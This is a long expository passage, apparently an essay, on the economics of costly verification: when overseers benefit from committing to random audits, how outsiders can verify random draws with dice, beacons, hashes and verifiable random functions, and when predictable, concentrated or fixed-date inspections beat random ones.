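Under the permit plan, the regulator must keep several promises it will regret. It must audit firms it knows are honest and give too little to the honest firms it doesn't audit. In the tax example, the office must refund money it could have kept. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) analyzes a related scheme and calls the first of these promises the most important. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) also concludes that audits must be enforceable commitments, and adds that the overseer must be able to collect the fines.

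A promise to check with a certain probability is hard to enforce by contract. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, points out that neither a worker nor a court can readily tell whether an employer checked at random with the promised probability. He thinks this is why many real contracts say that checks may happen but not how often.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, worked out what an overseer should do when it can't promise to audit. Pollrich (2015), in *Mediated Audits*, gives a simple version of the model. For example, a buyer orders goods from a supplier whose cost per unit is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer values q units at 3q − q²/20. If the buyer knew the cost, it would order 20 units from a low-cost supplier and 10 from a high-cost one, and pay only what they cost to make. An audit costs the buyer 5, and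 a supplier caught lying about its cost pays the buyer a fine of 50.

A low-cost supplier who claims high costs gains 1 on every unit, so the more the buyer orders from high-cost suppliers, the more audits it needs to deter lying. A buyer who can commit to an audit rate therefore cuts that order from 10 units to 9 and audits 18% of high-cost claims. The expected fine is then 0.18 × 50 = 9, which equals the gain from lying on 9 units, so nobody lies.

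A buyer that can't commit will audit only if enough claims are false for the expected fine to cover the cost of the audit. This requires 10% of high-cost claims to be lies, which means one low-cost supplier in nine lies. Since the buyer now breaks even on its audits, it has no reason to order less to save on audits. It orders 10 units, which raises the gain from lying to 10 and the audit rate to 20%. The buyer's expected profit falls from about 12.03 to 11.67.

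| | Buyer can commit | Buyer can't commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order from a supplier claiming high costs | 9 units | 10 units |
| Share of those claims that the buyer audits | 18% | 20% |
| Share of low-cost suppliers who lie | 0 | 1/9 |
| Buyer's expected profit | 12.03 | 11.67 |

In Khalil's model, auditing and lying increase together. In the factory example, the inspection rate was the same with and without a promise because nothing else in the game could change. Khalil's overseer also chooses the contract terms, and it prefers different terms when it can't make the promise. Khalil finds that the buyer then orders more from high-cost suppliers than it would with full information, which makes lying even more tempting.

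Insurers face a similar problem with claims. According to *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, when an insurer can't commit to an auditing strategy, a policyholder does best by lying some of the time.

### Promising the standards or promising the inspections

Some overseers can keep one of these promises but not the other. The US Environmental Protection Agency's emission standards have the force of law, but the agency can't guarantee how often it will inspect, because Congress sets its budget every year. Ahmadzadeh (2026) uses this example in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* and asks which promise is worth more.

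In his model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm. The firm wants a loose limit, while the regulator wants the strictest one the firm could live with. Only the firm knows what that limit is, though an inspection, which costs money, always reveals it. The regulator can't pay or fine the firm, and the firm can shut down if the limit is too strict, which leaves both sides with nothing. The dirtier the firm, the less the regulator gains from keeping it open.

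*If the regulator can promise both limits and inspections*, it divides firms into up to three groups. It gives the cleanest a common limit without inspection, inspects those in the middle at random, and sets limits that the dirtiest will refuse. Firms in the middle get a looser limit than they need, and an even looser one if an inspection confirms their report. As in the tax example, the reward goes mainly to inspected firms, because an inspection would stop a liar from collecting it. The regulator never inspects a whole group with certainty, because skipping a few inspections saves their full cost, and adjusting the limits to keep firms honest costs much less.

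The hardest promise for the regulator to keep is to allow the firm more pollution than it needs, even after an inspection has revealed exactly how little it could manage with. Ahmadzadeh considers full commitment an unrealistic assumption for this reason.

*If the regulator can promise only limits*, it can still give itself a reason to inspect. Firms in the middle request an inspection, and the regulator announces in advance that any firm that requests one and doesn't get it will face a limit too strict to meet. That limit would shut the firm down, and the regulator would lose what it gains from keeping the firm open. The regulator will therefore inspect as long as that gain exceeds the cost of the inspection.

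Suppose the limits firms need are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the regulator's loss is the square of any excess over what a firm needs, and an inspection costs 0.09. Ahmadzadeh's formula then gives a limit of 0.3 for firms that don't request an inspection. Raising it slightly would save the inspection cost on firms just above 0.3 but let every cleaner firm pollute a little more, and at 0.3 these effects balance. A firm that needs 0.5 requests an inspection and gets a limit of 0.5 if the regulator inspects. If the regulator doesn't, the limit is 0 and the firm closes.

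A regulator that hasn't promised to inspect can do as well with random inspections as with the best plan without them, but no better. It will randomize only if inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for it, so it would do just as well by inspecting every time. Doing so also leaves firms with less to gain from exaggerating, which lets the regulator tighten the limit for clean firms.

*If the regulator can promise only inspections*, it will give an inspected firm exactly the limit it needs, so it can't reward honesty. It also has trouble turning away the dirtiest firms, because it may be tempted to loosen the limit to keep them open. It can resist by inspecting some of the firms it would prefer to exclude. The firms still excluded are then so dirty that loosening the limit enough to admit them isn't worthwhile. Random inspections don't help here either. The regulator's payoff changes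 linearly with the share it inspects of the firms that haven't requested inspection, so one of the extremes, inspecting all of them or none, is at least as good as inspecting some at random.

Ahmadzadeh's example is the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007. By his account, the rules for verifying emissions were strict, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

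If the regulator can promise neither, the best equilibrium he finds has the same form, in which the regulator always inspects a middle group and never inspects anyone else.

| What the regulator can promise | Inspections in its best outcome | How well it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits and inspections | random, with a reward for honest firms | best |
| Limits only | certain, for firms that request them | as well as possible without random inspections |
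| Inspections only | certain, including some firms it would rather exclude | the same or worse |
| Neither | certain, for a middle group | no better than with inspections only |

When inspections are cheap enough that the regulator wants even the dirtiest firm to stay open, it does equally well with either promise alone. In that case, it only needs to promise to inspect any firm that asks, rather than commit to a full inspection policy. This is close to Halac and Yared's escape clause. *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* finds that the escape clause is always the best design when the overseer can't commit to outcomes it will later consider inefficient.

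These results depend on the order of events, so they don't make lotteries pointless for every overseer whose promises are weak. In Khalil's model, the supplier has already produced the goods when the buyer decides whether to audit. The buyer can no longer threaten to change the purchase order, so random audits and some lying remain. In Ahmadzadeh's model, the regulator sets the limit after any inspection, and the firm can still refuse it. That fits licensing a new plant better than policing an old one, because a strict fallback limit does nothing to bring an inspector to a factory that may already have dumped its waste.

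The results also depend on inspections always revealing the truth. Ahmadzadeh contrasts his model with Banks's 1989 model, in which inspections sometimes fail. In that model, agents of every type send the same message, so the overseer learns nothing from it.

### Substitutes for a promise

An overseer that can't trust itself to carry out audits can delegate them. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit only to the broad totals of its tax audits, because the public can't verify how it divides them among taxpayers. If the government delegates audit policy to a manager and pays the manager according to those totals, it can achieve as much as it could with full commitment. The manager then has a reason to carry out audits that the government would be tempted to skip.

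This assumes that the manager is honest. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that an auditor can be useless if the person being audited can corrupt them easily enough, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't solve the problem. Iossa and Legros (2004), in *Auditing and property rights*, suggest giving the auditor a stake. In their scheme, an auditor who reports that an asset is valuable receives it, and the person who looked after it gets money. For instance, a company that wants to take over a utility network could hold an option to buy the right to use the network at a fixed price, which would give it a reason to find out what the network is worth.

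Pollrich's solution is a mediator. In the buyer's example, about 9% of low-cost suppliers lie and escape an audit, and they make 10 units when 20 would be efficient. With a mediator, suppliers report their true costs in confidence, and the mediator picks the contract and advises the buyer whether to audit. The mediator can give these suppliers the larger order and pay them enough to make up for the lost chance to cheat. It still assigns some low-cost suppliers the smaller order and recommends auditing all of them, along with enough high-cost suppliers that the low-cost ones make up 10% of the audited group. The buyer is then just willing to follow the advice. Its expected profit rises from 11.67 to 11.89, which recovers over half of what it lost by being unable to commit.

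The scheme is ingenious but hard to imagine in practice. The buyer must not learn what the supplier told the mediator, or the buyer would know which audits were pointless. The low-cost suppliers in the audited group have told the mediator the truth and pay the fine anyway. Penalties must also be large, and Pollrich proves that below a certain level the buyer can't use audits profitably. He suggests that consultants who negotiate the contract could act as the mediator. His result still raises doubts about some arguments for delegation, because they compare delegation with simple contracts that a mediator could improve on.

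Strausz shows that an overseer can also gain by deciding earlier, when it knows less. He compares an employer who watches a worker live on video with one who records the video and, after seeing how the project turned out, decides whether to review it. An employer who could commit in advance would never lose by waiting, because they could ignore the outcome. Without commitment, a successful project makes the employer reluctant to review the recording, since the worker probably did the job. To motivate the worker to work and the employer to check, the contract then needs a bigger pay gap between workers who pass a check and those who fail, which can cost more than the extra information is worth.

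An inspector who will deal with the same factory for years has another reason to follow the draw. Skipping a visit saves the inspector 1, but if the factory finds out and stops believing the promise, the inspector loses 1.05 for each day of lost trust.

But the factory sees only the visits, not the draws, so it may not find out. Most days have no visit even when the inspector follows the rule, so one day without a visit is weak evidence that the inspector has broken it. An honest inspector can also lose trust through bad luck. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector can audit as often as they should. Every period without an audit is evidence that the inspector's capacity is limited, however hard the inspector is trying.

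Suppose the factory is 90% sure that the inspector visits on 25% of days, and sees a 10% chance that the rate is only 10%. After nine days without a visit, its confidence in the 25% rate drops to 64%. The visit rate it expects is then just below the deterrence threshold of 20%, so it starts dumping. An inspector who follows the 25% rule has a 7.5% chance of making no visits in the first nine days. If the factory could watch the draws, a run of days without visits would not damage the inspector's reputation. Ahmadzadeh adds that relying on reputation is more promising for a regulator that deals with many firms, but may also require an economy free of large shocks.

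### When the overseer should wait and see

In every case so far, the overseer has benefited from a promise it could keep. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, describe cases in which the overseer does better without one. They consider offenses, such as oil spills and thefts, that are visible before anyone knows who is responsible. In these cases, catching the offender also undoes some of the harm, since a thief may have to return the loot and a polluter may have to pay for the cleanup.

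The enforcer can commit in advance to the same level of investigation for every offense, or wait and match its effort to the size of the offense. In one of the paper's examples, the largest possible offense does harm of 1. Detection undoes all the harm, and the offender loses the gains and pays a penalty of 0.8 times the size of the offense. The enforcer's loss in the table is the remaining harm plus the cost of investigating.

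| | Size of the offense | Chance of detection | Enforcer's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides choose at once | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Enforcer commits first | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Enforcer waits | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The enforcer does better by committing in advance than by choosing at the same time as the offender, as in the factory example, and better still by waiting to see the offense. Offenders hold back when they know that a bigger offense will bring a more thorough investigation. Offenses are therefore only slightly larger than under commitment, while the enforcer detects barely half as many and spends much less on investigations.

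Whether the enforcer should commit depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If it is low, offenders hardly respond to a promise of more investigation, but they still want to avoid provoking an investigation. If there is no penalty beyond giving up the gains, a commitment achieves nothing, while waiting still leads offenders to restrain themselves. In another of Leshem and Tabbach's examples, where gains rise in proportion to the offense, the enforcer should commit only if the penalty is more than a quarter of the offender's gain.

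An overseer can match its effort to an offense only if it sees some sign of the offense before inspecting. Nobody notices the factory's dumping or a false tax return until someone inspects, so the case for promising a lottery still holds in those cases. Investors who receive a clean audit report are an intermediate case, because they may have private information that suggests the report is wrong. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models their choice between fixing in advance how thoroughly they will verify such reports and using their own judgment later.

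Leshem and Tabbach also restrict the enforcer to promising the same effort whatever the offense. An enforcer who could promise to catch every offender, and to spend nothing if there were no offense, would deter everyone and never have to investigate. They exclude this promise because it would be costly to establish and few people would believe it.

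## How can outsiders check that the draw was honest and was obeyed?

A factory that is promised an inspection on Monday knows by Monday night whether the inspector kept the promise. If the promise is only to visit with probability 0.2, the factory can't tell from that day alone, because a visit and no visit are both possible under that promise and under almost any other. Gómez, Hevia and Ortiz, who run a public source of random numbers at the University of Chile, explain in *Random UChile* that when a draw is truly unpredictable, every result is plausible, so a result that someone picked by hand can look just like one that chance produced.

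Many cases together are more informative than one. Suppose a tax office promises to audit 5% of returns and draws each one independently. The chance that n returns in a row go unaudited is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten returns and first falls below 5% at 59. Statisticians commonly reject a claim if the evidence had less than a 5% chance of arising under it. By that standard, it would take 59 returns in a row without an audit to reject the office's claim. A taxpayer who files once a year would need 59 years to run this test, but an association of accountants could pool its clients' records and run it in one season.

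An office that has stopped auditing altogether is the easiest to catch. One that quietly audits 2.5% of returns would audit none of 59 returns only 22% of the time, so the test would usually miss it. The accountants would need about 400 returns to catch it 79% of the time. They would expect 20 audits from an honest office and could raise the alarm at 12 or fewer, which would give a false alarm for an honest office 3.6% of the time.

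These figures assume independent draws. If the office draws whole towns, 59 returns from one town count as a single case. Counting audits also doesn't reveal how the office chose them. An office that audits exactly 5% of returns but picks every one by hand passes the test, as does one that removes its friends' returns before the draw. Outsiders therefore need to check whether the draw was random, whether the right cases were in the pool, and whether the overseer carried out the result.

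### A randomizer that didn't randomize

The US diversity visa program offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a D.C. Circuit appeals court judgment, describes how the draw for 2012 failed. The State Department received almost 15 million petitions and had to draw 100,000 winners, who could then apply for the visas. One program numbered the petitions roughly in order of arrival, and another was supposed to shuffle them but instead took them in the order they were stored on the hard drives. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day window. The other 2% won because the database had stored their later petitions in gaps on the drives.

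The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that managers had dropped a commercial program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a new one. Tests checked whether the new program drew the right total and gave each region the right limit, but not whether the order was random.

The department posted the results on May 1, 2011 and took them down on May 5, after complaints that almost all the winners had applied at the very start. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen that they had won. The department annulled the draw and held another, in which most of them lost, and some of them sued. The court sided with the department because the department's regulations required a random order, and because reinstating the first winners would have been at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw.

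The complaints exposed the error because it was enormous and because applicants knew when they had applied. If the program had included a few hundred favored people among the 100,000, comparing dates would not have revealed it. Allowing an overseer to annul a draw and hold another is also risky, because it can keep redrawing until it likes the result. In this case, the department's reason for annulling the draw had nothing to do with who had won, and a court examined that reason.

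### Dice at a public meeting

Some US states check elections with a risk-limiting audit. Officials examine a random sample of paper ballots and keep drawing more until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the steps for counties whose machines keep a record of each ballot card:

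1. On the tenth day after the election, the county uploads those records and its ballot manifest, which lists where it keeps every card. It also uploads a hash of each file. A hash is a short string that a fixed public formula produces from a file. Changing a single vote changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.
2. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting. Randomly chosen members of the audience take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a number of at least 20 digits, called the seed, which the state publishes immediately.
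3. Software uses a public formula to turn the seed into a list of cards. The same seed and manifests always give the same list, so anyone can recompute it.
4. At least two members of the county's audit board, from different parties, fetch the cards or watch staff fetch them. The board checks the seals on the containers and compares the votes on each card with the machine's record.

The order matters. A county that knew the seed first could arrange its manifest so that the draw missed any suspicious ballots.

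Georgia also uses dice. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice on November 12, 2026, to begin a record 20 audits. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger had no doubts about the results and didn't think the audits were really needed, but he wanted the public to be sure.

The dice only help to show that the draw was random. In Colorado, the hashes protect the pool, and the two-party teams make sure that somebody examines the right cards. A hash can show that the county hasn't changed its manifest since the tenth day, but not that the manifest was complete. The county also has to check that it has as many machine records as cards, but that check wouldn't reveal a box of ballots missing from both. The rule also lets the secretary of state change any of these requirements by order, so it is a weaker commitment than it looks.

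### Random numbers on a timetable

An office that draws cases every week can't hold a public meeting each time, but it can use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. In the design that NIST, the US standards agency, drafted in 2019, each output contains 512 random bits, a time stamp and a digital signature. A chain of hashes links the outputs, so the operator can't change an old one without being detected. The University of Chile's beacon publishes a number every minute. It mixes the output of physical devices with outside data, including the latest sizable earthquake in Chile and about five seconds of the university's radio broadcast.

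To use a beacon, the overseer fixes the list of cases and the selection formula, then announces that the seed will be the number the beacon publishes at, say, noon on Friday. Anyone can then rerun the draw. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, stresses that the procedure has to be specified precisely. If a tax office could decide afterwards whether to sort its list by name or by tax number, for example, it could choose between two draws.

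NIST suggests using beacons to select government officials for financial audits, both to prevent bias and to protect auditors from accusations of it. Gómez and colleagues describe a prototype for Chile's Comptroller General, which audits public spending and chooses public employees for audit partly at random. Its previous method was closed to outsiders, so critics could have dismissed the results as political persecution.

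If a beacon has only one operator, outsiders still have to trust that operator. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) notes that the owner, or anyone who breaks into the machine, can influence or predict the numbers. The League of Entropy, a group of organizations that includes the Chilean team, therefore produces numbers jointly, so that nobody can predict them unless enough members collude.

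As with dice, outsiders can't use a beacon to check whether the pool was complete or whether the audits took place. With a beacon, everyone also learns at the same moment who will be audited next. That does no harm if the cases are tax returns already filed, but a factory that knows an inspector is coming could stop dumping for the day.

### When the schedule has to stay secret

In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. It models a game in which the police commit to a strategy first and an attacker can watch the patrols for a long time before choosing a target. ARMOR calculates the best odds of covering each location, usually higher where an attack would do more harm, and then uses those odds to draw a schedule at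 random.

Scheduling checkpoints with software avoids the habits people fall into, but the police can still require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time and place, which may bring those habits back. Supervisors can compare the schedule with what officers did, but the public can't, because publishing the schedule in advance would help an attacker.

To keep the schedule secret until the inspections are over, the overseer can pick a secret seed, publish its hash, carry out the inspections and then reveal the seed. Outsiders can check that the seed matches the hash, rerun the draw and compare the result with the inspections that took place. Releasing old schedules reveals the odds, but attackers in ARMOR's model can already learn those.

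The hash proves that the overseer didn't change the seed, but not that it chose the seed blindly. With a 5% audit rate, about one seed in 400 selects both of two particular people, so an official who wanted to audit two critics could try seeds on a laptop until one selected both. To prevent this, the overseer should combine the secret seed with a beacon number that appears only after it has published the hash. This keeps the overseer from steering the draw and the public from predicting it. Outsiders should also treat a refusal to reveal the seed as a failure, because otherwise the overseer could discard draws it disliked.

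A verifiable random function lets the overseer prove the result of the draw for one case at a time. The overseer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It feeds each case number and a beacon number into the function, which returns a random-looking number and a proof. If the number falls in the lowest 5% of the range, the overseer audits the case. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that no other number was possible for that case, without learning the secret key. A tax office could prove to each taxpayer whether the draw had picked them, without publishing a list of names. *VeraSel* (2023) uses such functions to choose servers for a network that hides who is communicating with whom, and anyone can verify the choice.

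| Device | Was the draw random? | Were the right cases in the pool? | Did the overseer obey the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public dice | yes, if the overseer fixed the list and formula first | not covered | not covered, but everyone knows whom it should inspect |
| Public beacon | the same, if nobody controls the beacon | not covered | the same as for dice |
| Hash before, seed after | only in combination with dice or a beacon | a hash of the list shows that it hasn't changed, but not that it was complete | not covered, but outsiders can check the schedule later |
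| Verifiable random function | yes, if the overseer fixed its key before the beacon number appeared | not covered | not covered, but each case can ask for proof of its own result |

Sometimes the party under inspection holds all the evidence. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) covers the case of an institution that wants to prove the quality of its private test questions for AI systems by disclosing a random sample. The institution publishes a hash of every question and registers the list with several independent servers. A beacon number that appears a few seconds later determines which questions it must disclose.

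The main danger is that the institution draws repeatedly and shows only the result that suits it best. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are bad and each draw samples 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the bad ones. If the institution secretly draws five times, the chance that at least one sample misses them all rises to 88%.

Karamuk and colleagues also calculate the penalty needed to deter cheating, using the same threshold as in the factory example. If there is one bad question and a 10% chance of selecting it, the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain from cheating. If the institution can secretly make five draws and choose among them, the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain. Their protocol therefore accepts only one list under a name agreed in advance. Auditors ask the servers directly which list they hold, so the institution can't secretly discard an unlucky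 draw. The protocol can't show that the institution listed all its questions.

### The audits of Comey and McCabe

In July 2022 the New York Times reported that the IRS had selected two prominent opponents of Donald Trump for the random audits of its National Research Program. The IRS audited James Comey, the former head of the FBI, for 2017 and his deputy Andrew McCabe for 2019. The IRS first said that the program drew about 5,000 of the 153 million returns for 2017, according to a summary by NYSSCPA, a society of New York accountants. An average taxpayer therefore had about one chance in 30,000 of being selected.

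The striking coincidence couldn't show whether the draw was honest, because Trump had many prominent opponents and the selection of any two of them would have looked just as suspicious. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined the procedure instead. According to the findings quoted in The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Report*, the programs contained no code that would force the selection of particular taxpayers. A contractor who had not worked on the original draws reran them from the recorded seeds and got the same tax returns.

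After the first draw, the IRS lacked the staff to audit every return selected, so it drew again to cut the samples from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000. Officials didn't record the new seeds beforehand, and TIGTA warned that someone could have chosen a seed that kept specific taxpayers in the sample. It found no misconduct but said it was taking further steps to examine how officials had picked the seeds. In The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*, Eric Toder, a former Treasury official, said that nobody could definitively rule out such interference but that he was 99.99% sure there was none.

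The numbers support his confidence. If the second draw treated all returns alike, each man had about a 37% chance of staying in once he was in the original sample, and the chance that both stayed in was about 13%, which is unremarkable. The selection of both men for the original samples was the unlikely event, and the contractor could reproduce that part of the process.

TIGTA also found a programming error dating back to 2010. For most returns, the program went back to an earlier place in its list of random numbers instead of taking the next one, so the sample differed slightly from the one the sampling plan called for. Rerunning the same program can't expose this kind of error, so outsiders need to test the code as well as reproduce its results. The State Department's visa program, for example, would have produced the same winners every time.

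### What a firm concludes when nobody comes

Most firms and taxpayers see only whether an inspector turns up, not the seed or hash behind the draw. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* models a firm that loses confidence in an inspector who doesn't come. The inspector can be one of two types. A "constrained" inspector has a low, fixed chance of carrying out an audit in each period. A "functioning" one has a higher chance that depends on effort, though even its best effort sometimes fails to produce an audit. Some firms always comply, while others violate when they gain from it. An audit can miss a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship ends.

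If a constrained inspector audits with probability q and a functioning one with probability x, each period without an audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by

(1 − q)/(1 − x).

The factory in the earlier example began 90% sure that its inspector visited on 25% of days rather than 10%, and it started dumping after nine days without a visit. Each day without a visit multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. A visit multiplies them by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, which cancels the effect of about five days without one. After 20 days without a visit, the factory would think the lower rate was 81% likely and expect a visit on only 13% of days.

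In what the paper calls a capacity trap, an inspector who is able to audit tries as hard as possible because violations are likely, but the firm violates anyway because it has seen so few audits. The paper proves that this happens in every equilibrium after a long enough period in which the firm sees no audits, given certain conditions on payoffs and on how likely the firm is to be one that always complies. It doesn't prove that such a period will occur, and the period may have to be very long if the inspector and the firm care a lot about the future. An audit can end the trap even if it finds no violation, because it shows that the inspector is able to audit.

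A public draw would keep the factory from being misled when it goes unvisited by chance. It would also expose a broken promise to inspect, because a visit that was drawn but never made would be direct evidence of a problem.

Greater reliability also helps. The paper finds that, among inspection systems with the same average audit rate at the outset, expected enforcement falls less during a stretch without audits if the weakest inspectors audit more, even though the strongest then audit less. Suppose the two possible rates in the factory example were 19% and 24% instead of 10% and 25%. The factory would still expect a visit on 23.5% of days at first, but it would start dumping only after 57 days without a visit, rather than nine. An inspector who visits on 24% of days would almost never leave a gap that long.

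## When is a predictable or concentrated check better than a random one?

Suppose one inspector, who can visit one factory a day, is responsible for ten factories like the one in the running example. Each factory complies only if its chance of a visit is at least 0.2. If the inspector picks one of the ten at random each day, each factory's chance is 0.1, and dumping still earns it 1 a day on average. All ten therefore dump, even if the draw is honest and public.

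The inspector could instead name five factories, announce that it will visit no others, and pick one of the five at random each day. In the table, unnoticed dumping still costs 10, a visit that catches it costs 3, and a visit that finds nothing costs 1.

| Factories named | Chance of a visit at each | Factories that comply | Inspector's cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 93 |
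| 6 | 0.17 | 0 | 93 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 61 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 91 |

The inspector has to name the five publicly. If it chose them in secret, each factory would still estimate its chance of a visit at 0.1 and dump. But the inspector should keep each day's draw among the five secret until the visit.

A margin of safety meant almost no loss with one factory, but it means a large one here. The inspector has no spare visits, so it can raise the rate to 0.25 only by naming four factories instead of five, which leaves it 10 worse off. But if the true threshold is slightly above 0.2, naming five deters nobody and leaves the inspector 42 worse off than it expected. It should therefore name five only if it is at least 76% sure that 0.2 is enough, and otherwise name four.

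A second inspector would remove the dilemma, since two visits a day are enough to give all ten factories a rate of 0.2.

### Announcing where the checks will be

Exams raise the same problem, because they can test only part of a subject. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to police patrols that can watch only part of a road. He concludes that overseers should concentrate incentives when the people they oversee find it hard to comply. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the exam will cover.

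Suppose an exam has one question, equally likely to be on any of ten topics. A struggling student studies a topic only if the chance of a question on it is at least 0.2, while a strong student needs a chance of only 0.05. If the teacher reveals nothing, the strong student studies all ten topics and the struggling student studies none. If the teacher narrows the exam to five topics, both students study those five. The announcement helps one student and harms the other, so whether to make it depends on who is in the class.

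In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) ask how police should divide their attention among people who look equally likely to offend. In their opening example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to get caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to get caught, and 50 people offend. If half the citizens have brown eyes and the police check all of them, only about 25 people offend. Eye color is unrelated to crime in the example and just gives the police a way to divide people into groups.

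The general argument uses a curve showing the share of people who offend at each level of policing. If each additional check deters fewer people than the one before, the police should treat everyone alike. If there is a range in which additional checks deter more and more people, the police can reduce crime by policing one group at the top of that range and everyone else at the bottom. The overall crime rate then lies on a straight line between those two points, below the curve. Two points define the line, so the police never need more than two groups.

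The less heavily policed group should often still face some checks. Suppose half of the ten factories would comply at a visit rate of 0.05 and half need 0.2, and the inspector can't tell which are which. Five factories will dump if the inspector visits all ten at 0.1, or if he visits five at 0.2 and ignores the rest. Visiting three at 0.2 and seven at 0.05 takes slightly less than one visit a day and leaves an average of 3.5 dumping. Eeckhout and colleagues criticize Lazear's scheme for this reason, since it rules out testing topics outside the announced list.

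Their argument holds only if people know which group they are in before they act and can't change groups. A factory can't easily move, but a company that owns two could truck its waste from the one on the list to the one that isn't. The thief in the warehouse example would go to the unguarded warehouse. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, point out that concentrated policing may still be worthwhile for a time if offenders take time to learn where the police are.

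Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced some checks in advance, naming the section of highway and a six-hour period but not the direction of traffic or the exact place. A radar machine typically ran for three of the six hours and covered one of the two directions, so a driver had about a 25% chance of passing it. Without an announcement, the chance was 1–2%. Drivers had little reason to avoid the announced roads, because slowing down by 20 km/h over a whole section added only about three minutes to their trip.

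Announcements reduced speeding by between 2% and 19%, depending on the road and the statistical method. These are relative reductions, and few drivers were speeding to begin with. On one highway, for example, the share of drivers speeding fell from 5.0% to about 4.6%.

The police also behaved much as the theory predicts. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets they could issue more than doubled. They announced checks about five times as often, but each announced check was about as intense as before. However, a police force that always ran its radar in three-hour shifts would have done the same, even if it had no theory of deterrence. The data also cover only two levels of policing, so we can't tell whether the curve between them has the shape that makes crackdowns worthwhile. The study is good evidence that announced checks deter some speeding, but it doesn't show that they deter more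 than the same effort spread evenly.

### Fixed dates or surprise visits?

The factory's inspector has to keep the date secret because a visit reveals only what the factory is doing that day. Some inspections also reveal what happened earlier. For example, an investor who audits a start-up's books may find that the founder stopped working on the project a year ago. Announcing the date then helps cheats less, and it can even be cheaper than choosing a date at random.

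Suppose the founder earns a salary of 1 a year until the project ends and discounts future income at 10% a year. If the founder works, a breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year and ends the project. If the founder secretly idles, the salary continues until an audit exposes the idling and the investor shuts the project down. A founder who works expects 1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67 in discounted salary. A founder who idles and is never audited would get 1/0.1 = 10.

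The investor has to bring the idle founder's income down to 1.67. It can do this with an audit every 1.82 years, or with surprise audits at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, an average of one every two years. The surprise audits are less frequent but cost the investor more. After discounting, the investor expects to pay for 0.83 surprise audits before the breakthrough, compared with 0.50 scheduled ones. An honest founder has a 60% chance of finishing before the first scheduled audit, in which case the investor pays for no audits, but some surprise audits come in the first few months, when the founder has probably not finished.

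Let T be the time until the next audit and X = e^(−0.1T). The deterrent effect depends on the average of X, because an idle founder discounts at 0.1. The investor's cost depends on the average of X⁶, because the investor discounts at 0.1 and the honest project also ends at a rate of 0.5. The average of X⁶ is never less than the sixth power of the average of X, so randomizing T can only raise the cost of a given amount of deterrence.

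Random inspections are better, however, when the person being inspected has the job of preventing a disaster. Suppose a plant's operator earns 1 a year if it maintains the plant and 3 if it doesn't, but neglect causes breakdowns at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a breakdown closes the plant for good. An inspection reveals any past neglect, and the plant also closes if there was any. To get the operator to maintain the plant, a regulator must inspect every 5.5 years if the dates are fixed, but only every 10 years on average if they are random. The discounted cost is 1.37 inspections with fixed dates and 1.00 with random ones.

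An operator who neglects the plant expects it to break down before long, so an inspection matters a great deal if it is imminent and hardly at all if it is distant. With X defined as before, the cost depends on the average of X, and the deterrent effect depends on the average of X², which rises when the dates are more spread out. The regulator can't go as far as inspecting either immediately or never, because an operator who got through the first month would know that it was safe. Inspecting at a constant rate keeps the operator equally wary at all times.

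In general, fixed dates are better when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random dates are better when it mainly prevents breakdowns. If the two effects are equally strong, both schedules cost the same. Two complications matter in practice:

- Neglect may leave evidence only gradually. A second visit soon after the first would then reveal little, so the inspector should space its visits out. Fixed dates become best even for some maintenance jobs. For the others, the inspector should leave a fixed gap after each visit and randomize after that.
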